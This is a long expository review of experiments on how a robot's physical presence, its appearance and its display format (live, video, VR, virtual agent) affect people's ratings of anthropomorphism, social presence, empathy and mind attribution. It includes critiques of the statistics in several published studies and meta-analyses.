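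The comparison works only if the three versions match in everything else, including size, voice and timing. If people interact with the robot, the video also has to be live, because a recording cannot respond to them. The design lacks a fourth condition, a character that is in the room but has no body, so researchers can't check whether a real body matters more when it is nearby.

According to *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021), Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 experiments, but only six of the publications in their review compared a live robot with video of the same robot, and those six had conflicting results.

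### A health interview in four versions

Powers and colleagues had 113 people discuss their health habits with Pearl, a humanoid robot with a movable face. Pearl asked questions aloud and people typed their answers. Most questions were about topics such as exercise and flossing, but some were more sensitive, such as whether the person had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions: Pearl in the room, Pearl shown live on a large screen from another room, an animated Pearl on the large screen, or the animated Pearl on a computer monitor.

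| Average result | Agent on monitor | Agent on large screen | Filmed robot | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 19 | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Lifelikeness (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Sense of presence | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rating as "responsive" | 4.12 | 4.08 | 4.37 | 4.91 |
| Words about own bad behavior | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Minutes of conversation | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |

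Participants rated the robot in the room 1.1 points more lifelike than the agent on the monitor. Of this difference, 0.2 came from moving the agent to the large screen, 0.4 from replacing it with the filmed robot, and 0.5 from bringing the robot into the room. These figures suggest that presence matters at least as much as having a real body, but the two robots did not differ significantly from each other. Only the comparison of both robots with both agents was clearly significant. Powers and colleagues noticed afterwards that the robot in the room stood out from the other three conditions, but two of those were agents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presence.

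The lifelikeness scale asks whether the machine seems humanlike, lifelike, natural and not machinelike, and none of these items is plainly about a mind.

The results for disclosure were different. People wrote much less about their own bad behavior to the real robots than to the agents, but it made almost no difference whether the robot was in the room. The researchers attribute this to people worrying more about being judged by a robot, much as they hold back in front of another person. If so, the lower word counts are an implicit sign that people treated a robot with a real body as an observer, even when it wasn't in the room. However, people may have suspected that a researcher was listening through the robot. They also wrote less about the behavior without being significantly less likely to admit it.

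Pearl mentioned several activities that keep the mind active, such as crosswords and chess, and people later recalled an average of 2.5 of them after talking to an agent, 2.0 after the filmed robot and 1.4 after the robot in the room. A multiple-choice test of the same conversation showed no differences. Powers and colleagues suggest that people recalled less with the robot because it distracted them. Any entertaining machine could do that, so the recall result is no evidence about whether people saw a mind in the robot.

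The four versions also matched less closely than the design requires. Powers and colleagues call the agent on the large screen life-size, but its head was 13 inches wide and the robot's was 8. How large a head looks depends on its visual angle, which is 2 × arctan(width / (2 × distance)). Using the published distances, this angle was about 10 degrees for the robot in the room, 9 for the filmed robot, 12 for the agent on the monitor and 15 for the agent on the large screen. The agents' heads therefore looked bigger than the robots', so head size can't explain why the robots seemed more lifelike.

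Other mismatches could help explain the result. The researchers describe synchronizing the lips with the voice only for the robots. They also told all 113 people to "have a discussion with this robot", although 38 of them met an animation.

### One experiment in two papers

The same four researchers published a second paper, *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, in 2008, with Kiesler as first author. In a summary with the same title, Wright (2021) reports that people anthropomorphized the robot in the room most and rated it highest on every trait. Participants did not consider the agent a "real" robot, and some were disappointed to get it, which suggests that the instructions affected the comparison.

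The paper describes the same four conditions as the 2007 paper and quotes the same instruction word for word. In both papers, the robot in the room ranks highest on all six traits. The two almost certainly report on the same 113 people, so a pooled analysis should count the experiment only once.

The two papers differ on snacks. After the interview, people could help themselves from a bowl of candy bars and health bars. The 2007 paper reports no difference in the calories of the candy bars they ate, while Kiesler and colleagues reported that people who had met the robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack. This is weak evidence that a robot's presence changes behavior, because the result depends on how the snack choices were scored.

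### Real or present?

Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, concluded that a robot has to be real but does not have to be in the room. In their first experiment, 32 people each interacted with a person, a robot and an animated copy of the robot. Each was behind a panel with a slot about 3 by 7 inches, so participants saw only a pair of eyes. A recorded voice asked participants to move colored blocks, and the eyes looked at the relevant block. Participants found the robot more engaging, enjoyable, credible and informative than the animation, but not fairer or more reliable.

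These results are less certain than they look. The published tests have about 2,300 error degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information behind a test), far too many for 32 people. The researchers seem to have treated every answer as independent, although each person gave dozens.

The first experiment could not show whether the robot did better because it was real or because it was in the room. Kidd and Breazeal therefore built a more elaborate robot, with a face and a body that could lean across the table. Half of 82 new participants sat opposite it, and the other half saw it live on a television in the same place. Participants either worked on a desert survival problem with the robot or listened to it read a lesson and answered its questions. The in-room and television groups did not differ significantly on any of eight scales, including likeability, trustworthiness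 and engagement.

Kidd and Breazeal took this to mean that presence makes no difference, and concluded that the robot's advantage in the first experiment came from being real. To support that conclusion, they would have needed to test an animated version of the new robot, which they did not do. Their claim about presence is also shaky, because with 41 people in each group, even identical averages would have left a 95 percent confidence interval for *d* of about −0.43 to 0.43, which includes moderate effects in either direction.

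In *Does the Goal Matter?*, Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021) tested all three conditions in one experiment and found the opposite pattern. They used Furhat, a robot head that projects an animated face onto a mask from the inside, which makes it easy to show the same face on a screen. Each of 45 people named the emotions in facial expressions made by the physical robot, a recording of it and a virtual agent. The three heads were the same size and about a meter away.

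People then rated each version on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale, from 1 to 5. The physical robot scored 3.10, the recording 2.67 and the virtual agent 2.53. Presence added 0.43 points over the recording, a clearly significant difference, while the recording's real body added 0.14 points over the virtual agent, which was not significant.

The two experiments differ in ways that might explain their conflicting results. Kidd and Breazeal showed each person one version of the robot, while everyone in Perugia and colleagues' experiment saw all three and could compare them. Comparison makes differences easier to detect, but people may also guess what the researchers are interested in. The video was live in the earlier experiment and recorded in the later one. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and a robot can seem more humanlike in the room without seeming any more trustworthy.

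### How a humanlike face changes the comparison

Perugia and colleagues also varied the robot's face. A third of the participants saw a humanlike face made from photographs, a third saw Furhat's standard cartoonish face, and a third saw a blend of the two. After each version of the robot, participants rated its co-presence from 1 to 5. This rating covers only the feeling that the robot was there with them.

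| Felt co-presence | Virtual agent | Filmed robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoonish face | 4.10 | 3.70 | 4.27 |
| Blended face | 3.71 | 3.07 | 3.53 |
| Humanlike face | 3.79 | 4.00 | 4.04 |

With the cartoonish and blended faces, people felt the recording was less present than the other two versions. With the humanlike face, the three versions did not differ significantly. Perugia and colleagues suggest that a humanlike appearance creates a feeling of co-presence whether or not there is a body in the room. If that is right, an experimenter who tests only one robot may find or miss an effect of presence, depending on the robot's face.

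Three groups of about 15 people and a two-item scale provide limited evidence for this conclusion. The faces also did not differ as much as the researchers had planned. People rated the humanlike face as significantly more anthropomorphic than the blend, but not than the cartoonish one. The face did not clearly change the effect of presence on anthropomorphism ratings (*p* = .071), so the finding applies only to co-presence.

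On another scale, which came closer to mind attribution, people felt they understood the physical robot's emotions better than the virtual agent's (3.45 versus 3.17). The recording scored 3.27, which did not differ significantly from either. But people had just spent the session naming facial expressions, so they may have been rating how easy the face was to read.

The researchers also filmed the participants to see how often they copied the expressions without being asked. They expected people to copy the physical robot most, because people tend to mimic those they like. People did like the physical robot best, but they copied it least. Within the first second, they copied 53 percent of its expressions, compared with 56 percent of the virtual agent's and 66 percent of the recording's. A further analysis linked copying to uncertainty about the emotion, so in this task people may have copied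 expressions more to work out the emotion than out of liking. Using mimicry as an implicit measure of social connection would therefore have ranked the physical robot last.

### One scene, live and in three kinds of video

Mara and colleagues kept the robot's behavior constant by having participants watch a conversation rather than take part in it. At a technology museum in Austria, 119 people watched a scene of about four and a half minutes between an actor and Roboy, a childlike humanoid 1.2 meters tall. The two discussed appointments, web searches and a birthday present. One group watched the scene live. The others saw a recording from the same viewpoint in a virtual reality (VR) headset, on a 3D screen with glasses, or on an ordinary screen.

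| Average rating (1 to 7) | Live | VR | 3D | 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | 4.88 | 4.48 | 3.86 | 3.43 |
| Human likeness | 3.53 | 2.91 | 3.30 | 3.11 |

Immediacy, the feeling of being in the middle of the scene with Roboy within reach, was clearly higher live than on either screen. In VR it was nearly as high as live, with no significant difference. But the VR group gave Roboy the lowest rating for human likeness, significantly below the live group's (*p* = .006), which Mara and colleagues found surprising. Feeling close to a robot therefore doesn't always make it seem more human. However, participants rated human likeness on items such as whether the robot seemed synthetic or real, so a headset's picture quality might lower the score regardless of what people think of the robot.

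Researchers usually choose between a live robot and an ordinary video, and perceived human likeness did not differ significantly between those two (*p* = .088). The four groups also did not differ significantly in how eerie or likable they found the robot, or in their interest in buying a Roboy. Mara and colleagues concluded that it is reasonable for now to assume that people respond to live and recorded robots in much the same way.

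Their data do not strongly support this. The live group rated the robot's human likeness 0.42 points higher than the ordinary video group did (*d* of about 0.43, 95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.1 to 0.9). Perugia and colleagues' significant difference between the physical and filmed robot corresponds to a *d* of about 0.57, so the two results are more similar than their *p* values suggest. With 30 people per group, an experiment would fail to detect a true *d* of 0.43 about six times in ten. Detecting it four times in five takes about 85 people per group. Mara and colleagues acknowledge that they planned their sample to find only medium or larger effects.

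The live audience also only watched the robot, which did not turn to them, answer them or react to what they did. Presence might have a larger effect in a real conversation, where a robot in the room can do these things.

### Odd requests and personal space

In one experiment that Mara and colleagues cite, people moved books for a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video link. Both groups readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it. But people were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was in the room, and they kept a greater distance from it.

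A flat picture can make it hard to see where a robot is pointing, so people on the video link might have refused because they misunderstood. To rule this out, the researchers gave another group a second video view that made the gestures clearer. The results stayed the same.

Of the experiments with a filmed robot, this one gives the best evidence that presence can change what people do. But people could behave this way without seeing a mind in the robot. A robot in the room can hit someone, so people have good reason to stand back from it, as they would from a forklift. And people who carry out a robot's odd request may be obeying the experimenters, who obviously set it up to make the request.

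### Feeling sorry for a robot

Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, studied empathy. Each participant played Sudoku with Nao, a humanoid robot about 57 centimeters tall, which made small talk between moves. A hidden person controlled it. After about five minutes, Nao started to twitch, stutter and talk nonsense. It then said it had a computer virus and was afraid of losing its memory, and asked the participant not to tell the researcher. The researcher came in anyway, looking bored, and pretended to press a reset button. Nao introduced itself again in a different voice and asked for the participant's name.

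Participants rated how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "sympathetic", "sad" and "uneasy", for a total between 24 and 120. Those who had played with the physical robot averaged 66, and those who had played with an animated Nao on a screen averaged 55. A third group averaged 56 with a mixed-reality version, which showed the animated Nao on a live picture of the real table. The mixed-reality version comes closest to the missing fourth condition, a character in the room without a body, but people still saw it on a display.

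The physical robot's advantage over the screen is large (*d* of about 0.9), but the groups had only 12 to 14 people and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.7. The physical group may also have come from an earlier test. Seo and colleagues had first tested the story with 12 people who saw the physical robot lose its memory and 12 who didn't. The average, standard deviation and standard error for the 12 who saw it are identical to those of the physical group in the main experiment. If these are the same people, the researchers did not recruit all three groups at the same time.

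People who played with the physical Nao and never saw it lose its memory averaged 55. Scores for the simulated robots were about the same, so people may have felt no extra empathy when a simulated robot lost its memory. Seo and colleagues recommend testing this directly.

The study had no filmed robot, so the result can't show whether a robot has to be in the room to get this reaction. Seo and colleagues point out that the simulated robots also looked smaller and made no gear noise. The questionnaire covers only the participant's own feelings. Feeling sorry for Nao could mean that people think it can suffer, but people also feel sorry for characters in films.

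### When size and distance match

*Are Robots Social Beings?* (Konrad, Gamage and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at the University of Canberra that compared a physical robot with a virtual version, controlling for size, distance and the way it responded. People reported more social presence with the physical robot. Because of the controls, the usual objection that the robot was bigger or closer doesn't apply. However, the physical robot was both real and in the room, so either could explain the difference.

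An earlier pilot, *Physical vs. virtual agent embodiment and effects on social interaction* (Thellman, Silvervarg and colleagues, 2016), had a different result. It followed up a claim in *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) that robots' advantage over virtual agents comes from their presence. The pilot's results suggest that an agent's social presence matters for how people interact with it, but that this social presence may not depend on whether the agent is physically or virtually present.

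Both studies were pilots, so neither is conclusive. They may also have measured different things, since Konrad and colleagues found that measures of social presence did not always agree within their own study. And someone can feel that they are in another being's company without having a view on whether it plans or has feelings.

### Which experiments measured mind attribution

None of these researchers report asking people whether the robot had a mind, or asking them to rate its agency and experience separately. Some of their measures provide better evidence about mind attribution than others.

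| Experiment | Main outcomes | Does it measure mind attribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Powers and colleagues | Lifelikeness, traits, disclosure, memory | Disclosure is a possible implicit sign |
| Kidd and Breazeal | Liking, engagement, credibility | No |
| Perugia and colleagues | Anthropomorphism, liking, social presence, mimicry | Partly, through one item on consciousness and the ratings of understanding its emotions |
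| Mara and colleagues | Human likeness, immediacy, liking | No |
| Book moving | Compliance, personal space | No |
| Seo and colleagues | Empathy | Indirectly, if people pity the robot because they think it can suffer |
| Konrad and colleagues | Social presence | No |
| Thellman and colleagues (2016) | Social presence | No |

Together, the experiments make it likely that people find a robot somewhat more humanlike when it is in the room with them than when they see it on video. They don't show whether people also think it has more of a mind when it is in the room.

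### A checklist of confounds

Anyone running or judging a comparison of this kind can check the following:

- Size: does the robot take up the same visual angle in every condition? Measure the width of the head and the viewing distance, because "life-size" is not precise enough.
- Framing: can people see the same parts of the body? Powers and colleagues' large screen cut off the bottom of the filmed robot.
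- Picture quality: could blur or missing depth make the robot look less real? An extra group with a better display helps to check this.
- Sound: do people hear the same voice and the same motor noise? A recording of the motors can accompany a virtual agent.
- Movement and timing: do the lips, gestures and pauses match? One program should control all versions where possible.
- Responsiveness: can the robot react to the person in every condition? A live robot and a recording differ in this as well as in presence.
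- Physical contact: could the robot touch or hit the person? If so, the distance people keep may only show caution.
- Expectations: did everyone get an accurate description of what they were about to meet? Someone who expects a robot and gets an animation may mark it down out of disappointment.
- Novelty: had people seen a robot like this before? A few minutes with it before the experiment starts can reduce the effect of surprise.
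- Participants: did the researchers assign people at random and test all the groups over the same period? Language skills also need checking if the robot speaks.

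## Reading the pooled evidence on physical presence

Most experiments on presence are too small to settle much on their own, so several teams have pooled their results. Two reviews concluded that people usually respond better to a physical robot than to the alternatives, while a later one found no significant difference. The reviewers disagree partly because they compared different things and combined the results differently.

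### Counting which version did better

In *The benefit of being physically present*, Li surveyed 33 experiments that compared robots in the room with filmed robots ("telepresent" in Li's terms) or virtual agents. For each outcome, Li recorded which version did better but did not average the sizes of the differences. Robots in the room were more persuasive and made a better impression than filmed robots or virtual agents, and people performed better with them than with filmed robots. People responded about equally to filmed robots and virtual agents, so Li attributed the advantage to the robot's presence rather than its body. Li's reasoning is the same as in the three-condition experiment, but it compares results across separate studies.

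According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, Li found 39 effects in 12 studies that compared co-present with filmed robots. Of these effects, 79 percent favored the robot in the room and 10 percent favored the filmed one. If presence made no difference, the two shares should be about equal. However, each study supplied about three effects on average, and someone who enjoys a robot's company will probably also rate it as more helpful and trustworthy. The 39 effects are therefore much weaker evidence than 39 independent results would be. Researchers also tend to report the outcomes that worked, so the count may overstate the advantage of presence.

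Li's other finding, that filmed robots and virtual agents do equally well, is harder to support by counting results. If neither consistently does better, the true difference could be zero or too small for the experiments to detect.

Deng and colleagues also counted results, but by study. Of their 65 studies, published from 2003 to 2017, 41 had only positive results for the physical robot, 10 had mixed results that leaned positive, 10 were neutral, and 4 leaned negative or were wholly negative. Of the 57 studies that measured how people perceived the agent, 43 favored the physical robot. For task performance, the reviewers report that 71 percent of studies were positive, or 37 of 52, although their text says that 57 studies measured it.

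Deng and colleagues appear to have called a result neutral when it was not statistically significant, which matters a lot with small samples. If ten teams each test 30 people per group and the true *d* is 0.43 in every experiment, about four will get a significant result, but nine or ten will find a higher average when the robot is in the room. A reviewer who counts significant results will call this evidence mixed, while one who counts directions will call it nearly unanimous, and neither count measures the size of the effect.

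Deng and colleagues' review also made a broader comparison than Li's, setting physical robots against virtual or disembodied agents of all kinds. The agent with a real body was therefore usually also the one in the room. Their count supports the view that people tend to prefer a physical robot to whatever researchers compare it with, but it doesn't show whether presence is the reason. "Perception" in their review also covers everything from comfort to loneliness.

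### Whether findings carry over from pictures to robots

In *Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research*, Roesler and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments on humanlike robot design and compared those that used depictions, such as photos or videos, with those that used physical robots. They found that depictions can overstate the effect of a humanlike design on subjective outcomes, such as ratings, and understate its effect on objective ones, such as behavior. This matters because many researchers test humanlike designs with depictions and assume that the results hold for real robots.

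This differs from asking whether presence has an overall effect. Suppose a silicone face raises IVO's average humanlikeness rating from 3.0 to 4.0 on video, but only from 3.4 to 3.6 in the room. The average across both faces is 3.5 in either setting, so presence has no overall effect. Yet a researcher who tested the face only on video would report an effect five times as large as the one in the room.

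The opposite can also happen. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), changes in a robot arm's motion affected Godspeed ratings of anthropomorphism, animacy and perceived intelligence when people watched the physical arm. None of these ratings changed significantly when people watched on video, but a faster withdrawal of the arm still changed what they thought the robot intended, a judgment closer to mind attribution than the Godspeed scores. The contrast between the physical arm and the video needs some caution, because an effect that is significant in only one group may still be the same size in both. To show that the effects differ, researchers have to test the difference between them directly.

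### How the 2025 meta-analysis worked

In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) averaged effect sizes, which the two counting reviews had not done. They concluded that non-physical robots are "viable alternatives" to physical ones in research. Whether the data support this conclusion depends on several choices they made.

They searched four databases in May and June 2024. Google Scholar returned 73,200 results, so they read these page by page and stopped at the 25th page, the first with nothing eligible. Removing duplicates left 632 records, and screening titles and abstracts left 84. They added 58 from earlier reviews, including those by Li and by Deng and colleagues, read the full texts and kept 77 publications.

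Each study had to compare a robot in the room with a version that was not in the room, on the same outcome. The two versions could not be drastically different robots, and people had to interact with them directly, which rules out experiments like Mara and colleagues', where the audience only watched. These rules remove many of the confounds of comparing across studies. But the versions not in the room include video, on-screen simulations and virtual reality, which mixes filmed robots with virtual agents. An average over all of them can't test Li's claim that presence matters and a real body does not.

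The team then sorted the outcomes into 16 groups and analyzed three of them: anthropomorphism, social presence and engagement. Only some publications gave enough statistics to calculate an effect size: 12 for anthropomorphism, 12 for social presence and 10 for engagement. These add up to the 34 studies in the abstract, but two of them almost certainly report the same experiment. They are Powers and colleagues' 2007 paper, in the anthropomorphism set, and their 2008 paper, in the social presence set.

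Where a publication did not report *r*, the team calculated it from other statistics. This calculation can go wrong when each person sees every version of a robot. For example, Perugia and colleagues reported a partial eta squared of 0.280 for the effect of the robot's version on anthropomorphism. That figure is a share of the variation that remains after stable differences between people are removed. Someone might enter its square root, 0.53, as *r*. But the physical robot scored higher than the recording by a *d* of about 0.57, which is an *r* of only 0.27.

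### Correcting for noisy scales and removing outliers

Random error in a questionnaire makes the difference between two groups look smaller relative to the spread of scores. Esterwood and colleagues corrected for this with Cronbach's alpha. The usual formula divides the observed *r* by the square root of alpha, so an *r* of 0.15 becomes 0.18 with an alpha of 0.7 and 0.16 with an alpha of 0.9. The correction widens the study's confidence interval, and it doesn't help if a scale reliably measures the wrong thing, such as an anthropomorphism score that mostly reflects the robot's surface features.

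Next the team looked for outliers by repeating each analysis with one study left out at a time. They removed one study of anthropomorphism, three of social presence and one of engagement. These included both papers on Powers and colleagues' experiment. People in that experiment found the robot in the room most lifelike, so removing the experiment probably moved the anthropomorphism average toward zero.

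If physical presence matters only in certain settings, experiments in those settings will look like outliers, so removing outliers makes less sense here than it would if they were probably mistakes. Esterwood and colleagues report that including the outliers did not significantly change the results, and they put those analyses in an appendix. Still, the average for social presence leaves out a quarter of its studies, which is a reason to be wary of it.

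### The sign of the result

The main results are in the table below. The fifth column converts each interval with *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²), the inverse of the earlier formula for two groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Studies | Average *r* | 95% interval for *r* | Same interval as *d* | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | −0.015 | −0.178 to 0.151 | −0.36 to 0.31 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | −0.90 to 0.32 | 79% |
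| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | −0.90 to 0.08 | 75% |

A negative *r* could favor either robot, depending on which one the analysts coded as zero, and Esterwood and colleagues don't define the coding. But they describe the result as the effect "of using non-physical representations of robots as opposed to physically collocated robots", which suggests that the physical robot is the baseline and a negative *r* means lower scores for the robot that isn't in the room. This also fits the earlier reviews, in which physical robots mostly did better. If so, all three averages favor the physical robot, by almost nothing for anthropomorphism and by a *d* of about 0.24 for social presence and 0.39 for engagement. The team published its data and code, so anyone reusing these numbers should check the sign there first.

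### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

All three intervals include zero, and Esterwood and colleagues inferred that presence does not affect these outcomes. But the anthropomorphism interval includes an advantage of 0.36 for the robot in the room, which is larger than the *d* of 0.3 in the IVO example, and an advantage of 0.31 for the other version. For social presence and engagement, the intervals include advantages of 0.90 for the robot in the room, a large effect by the usual convention. So the data are compatible both with no effect of presence and with effects that would matter to anyone designing an experiment.

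The interval is wide partly because the studies disagree. The 11 anthropomorphism studies had 642 participants in total. If one experiment had split those participants into two equal groups, the interval for *d* would extend about 0.15 on either side of the average, less than half as far as the actual interval does.

I² measures how much of that disagreement is more than chance. It starts from Q, a sum of the squared distances between each study's result and the average, in which more precise studies get more weight. If every study had the same true effect, Q would be close to the number of studies minus one, here 10. Q was actually 28.11, so I² = (28.11 − 10) / 28.11, or 64 percent. About two thirds of the variation between the studies therefore comes from something other than sampling error. (The formula also helps to catch misprints. The paper gives Q as 3.87 for social presence, which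 would make I² zero. A Q of 38.7 gives the published 79 percent.)

I² is the proportion of the variance that reflects real differences between studies, so it doesn't show how far apart the true effects are. The published variance of the anthropomorphism results, 0.049, gives an estimate. If 64 percent of that variance is real, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.18 in units of *r*. A similar new experiment could easily have a true *r* from about −0.4 to 0.4, or a *d* from −0.9 to 0.9. This is a rough calculation from 11 studies, but a spread that wide explains how Perugia and colleagues could find a clear advantage for the physical robot without contradicting an average near zero. It also makes the average a poor guide to what will happen with a particular robot and task.

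Esterwood and colleagues looked for an explanation by separating studies that used screens from those that used virtual reality. For social presence, the average *r* was −0.25 on screens (interval −0.57 to 0.04) and −0.001 in virtual reality (−0.45 to 0.45). Their conclusion that the type of display was unlikely to matter is premature, because there were only four virtual reality studies and the interval for them reaches a *d* of 1 in both directions. Going by the averages, showing a robot on a screen may reduce social presence somewhat, while showing it in a headset may not. That would fit Mara and colleagues' finding that people in a headset felt nearly as close to the robot as the live audience did.

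Esterwood and colleagues also write that their engagement result contradicts Roesler and colleagues, who had found a difference on objective outcomes. As the silicone face shows, both could be right, because Roesler and colleagues measured how well humanlike design works in each format rather than how engaged people are.

### What the averages leave out

None of the three outcomes is mind attribution. All the anthropomorphism measures were self-reports, mostly custom scales or versions of the Godspeed questionnaires. If a robot's physical presence raised people's ratings on the "conscious" item of the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale by half a point and changed nothing else, the five-item average would rise by 0.1, which a pooled analysis of this size would not detect. Social presence and engagement are even less closely related to mind attribution.

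The pooled evidence therefore can't show that presence leaves mind attribution unchanged. It also gives no support to the view that presence increases it.

### Newer syntheses

A newer preprint, *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, uses similar methods to study people's acceptance of robots. It covers 30 studies with 1,944 participants and finds an average *r* of 0.07, with a 95 percent interval of −0.02 to 0.16. (The abstract labels the number *r*², but a squared correlation can't be negative.) Converted to *d*, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.32, much narrower than those for anthropomorphism or social presence. The average advantage in acceptance is probably small, whichever robot the positive sign favors. Results again varied between studies more than chance would explain, and the display, the type of measure and the field of application did not account for the variation.

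Esterwood and three colleagues have since argued in *Science Robotics* that researchers should stop asking whether virtual robots are valid stand-ins and ask when, where and for whom they are. Hindi (2026) writes in *Do robots need bodies* that a physical robot may be essential for studying tasks that involve physical risk or handing over objects. In the same article, the co-author Lionel Robert suggested that physical presence may not matter for verbal cues or persuasion, but said that nobody really knows yet. The persuasion example is surprising because Li found robots more persuasive when they were in the room.

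Touch is another possible explanation. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) cites earlier work in which a physical robot produced more social presence than a virtual one when people could touch it, but the same or less when they could not. Perhaps people find it frustrating to be told not to touch a robot in front of them, but don't expect to touch a virtual one. Deng and colleagues noticed that unfavorable results clustered by the robot's social role within a task, for example among the most peer-like robots in creative tasks. There were only seven negative results on perception, spread over several tasks, so such clusters could easily arise by chance.

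### Planning a study that could settle the question

Suppose a team wants to know whether IVO's physical presence changes how much people think it can feel. One group meets IVO in person, and another interacts with it over a live video link. The main outcome is the experience rating, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Before collecting data, the team has to decide how small a difference would be too small to matter. There is no formula for this. Suppose they choose a *d* of 0.2, which is 0.2 points on the scale if the standard deviation is 1. They can then run an equivalence test, which uses one one-sided test to try to rule out a true effect of −0.2 or lower and another to try to rule out one of 0.2 or higher. If they can rule out both at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that any effect of presence is smaller than 0.2 in either direction. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent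 confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

Esterwood and colleagues' anthropomorphism result would fail this test, because its 90 percent interval for *d* runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.24. An experiment with 30 people per group could not pass even if both groups had identical averages, because its interval would run from about −0.43 to 0.43.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

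*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.2² ≈ 429

Here 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided test at 5 percent, and 1.282 gives an 80 percent chance of passing both tests if the true effect is zero. An ordinary two-sided test needs slightly fewer people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2, because the sum in brackets becomes 1.960 + 0.842.

| Smallest effect that matters (*d*) | People per group to show equivalence | People per group to detect an effect of that size |
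|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 429 | 393 |
| 0.3 | 191 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 63 |

The team should run both tests. With 429 people per group, an observed *d* of 0.05 would count as equivalent, while a *d* of 0.15 would be significantly different from zero and not equivalent. A *d* of 0.10 would be neither, and the team would have to report an inconclusive result. This outcome is quite likely if presence has a real but tiny effect. With a true *d* of 0.1, the team would demonstrate equivalence only about 43 percent of the time, and would need more than 1,200 people per group to raise that to 80 percent.

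These are big numbers for a robotics laboratory. The live video group also needs the real robot, so 20-minute sessions for 858 people would require 286 hours with IVO. If each person saw both versions and their two ratings correlated at 0.5, about 214 people would be enough. But people who see both may guess what the study is about, and their first meeting with IVO may affect the second. Several laboratories could instead share the work of a two-group study.

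The two groups' average ratings can also match because of the scale. If nearly everyone in both groups gives IVO a 1 for pain and fear, the averages will match whether or not presence has an effect. The team therefore needs a third group whose ratings should differ, such as people who meet IVO in the room after watching it react to damage. If the experience rating doesn't change there either, the scale isn't sensitive enough for the study, and equal averages in the other two groups are little evidence that presence has no effect. A pilot can check this before the main study starts.

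Even a precise result for IVO would apply to only one robot. To find out when presence matters, researchers need to vary the likely reasons for its effect within one experiment. For example, half of the in-person group could take a parcel from the robot, and half of the video group could take one from a dispenser that the robot operates. Testing whether presence matters more with a parcel than without one means comparing two differences, which is much noisier than measuring one. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between the two effects takes about 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in total. A single laboratory is unlikely to recruit that many, so it should publish the average and standard deviation for every item in every group, and the correlation between ratings if people saw more than one version. Later reviewers could then pool the "conscious" item by itself.

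## Changing a robot's looks

Looks are easier to vary than presence, because researchers can show people pictures online instead of the robot itself. They usually blend a photo of a robot into a photo of a person, compare different real robots, or give one robot several faces.

Blending, or morphing, produces a series of images that become more human in small, equal steps. But the images in the middle show machines that nobody has built, and a careless blend can leave smudges or double edges that put people off. Photos of real robots avoid these problems, but real robots differ in much more than how human they look. Nao is much smaller than a life-size android, so comparing them may also mean comparing a toy with an expensive machine. Swapping the face of a single robot, as Perugia and colleagues did with Furhat, keeps the body, voice and program the same. The change is limited, though, since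 a new face on a screen doesn't make a robot on wheels look like a person.

### Morphing a robot into a person

In *Seeing Minds in Others*, Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016) morphed a mechanical robot head into a smoother humanoid head, and that head into a photo of a person, in steps of 10 percent that produced 21 images. They recruited 160 people online, who rated each image from 1 to 7 on whether it looked alive and whether it looked like it had a mind. They also rated whether the figure shown would feel pain if it tripped and fell, would like to hang out with friends, and would be an interesting conversationalist.

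Ratings rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 points per step between the mechanical head and the humanoid one. They stayed nearly flat until the image was about 25 percent human, then rose by 0.35 to 0.59 points per step. A second experiment, with 158 people, 11 of the images and 39 questions, found the same pattern, except that ratings began to rise faster at about 50 percent human. Martini and colleagues propose that people first decide whether something could have a mind at all, and only then does a more human look raise their ratings of particular mental states.

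The evidence for a sharp bend comes mainly from the second experiment. The researchers compared possible shapes using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. In the first experiment, two straight lines and a smooth curve scored almost the same, at 73.77 and 74.14. In the second, the two lines scored much better, at 74.33 against 142.01 for the curve.

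Martini and colleagues also report that the bend came at the same point for every mental state, as their theory predicts. Their published estimates for the first experiment contradict this. Converted to percentages, they put the bend for feeling pain at about 37 percent human (95 percent interval 30 to 45) and the bend for looking alive at about 9 percent (0 to 18). So a face may have to look more human before people think it can feel pain than before they think it looks alive. In the second experiment, the bends for all eight groups of questions did fall close together, between 49 and 54 percent. But that experiment used no images between 40 and 60 percent human, so it had little chance of detecting small differences.

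In the second experiment, ratings of emotions rose faster after the bend than ratings of cognitive skills. The mechanical head scored 1.61 for emotions and 2.71 for cognitive skills, and the fitted lines for both end near 7 at the photo of the person, so the emotion ratings had further to rise. Their faster rise doesn't necessarily mean that looks matter more for emotions.

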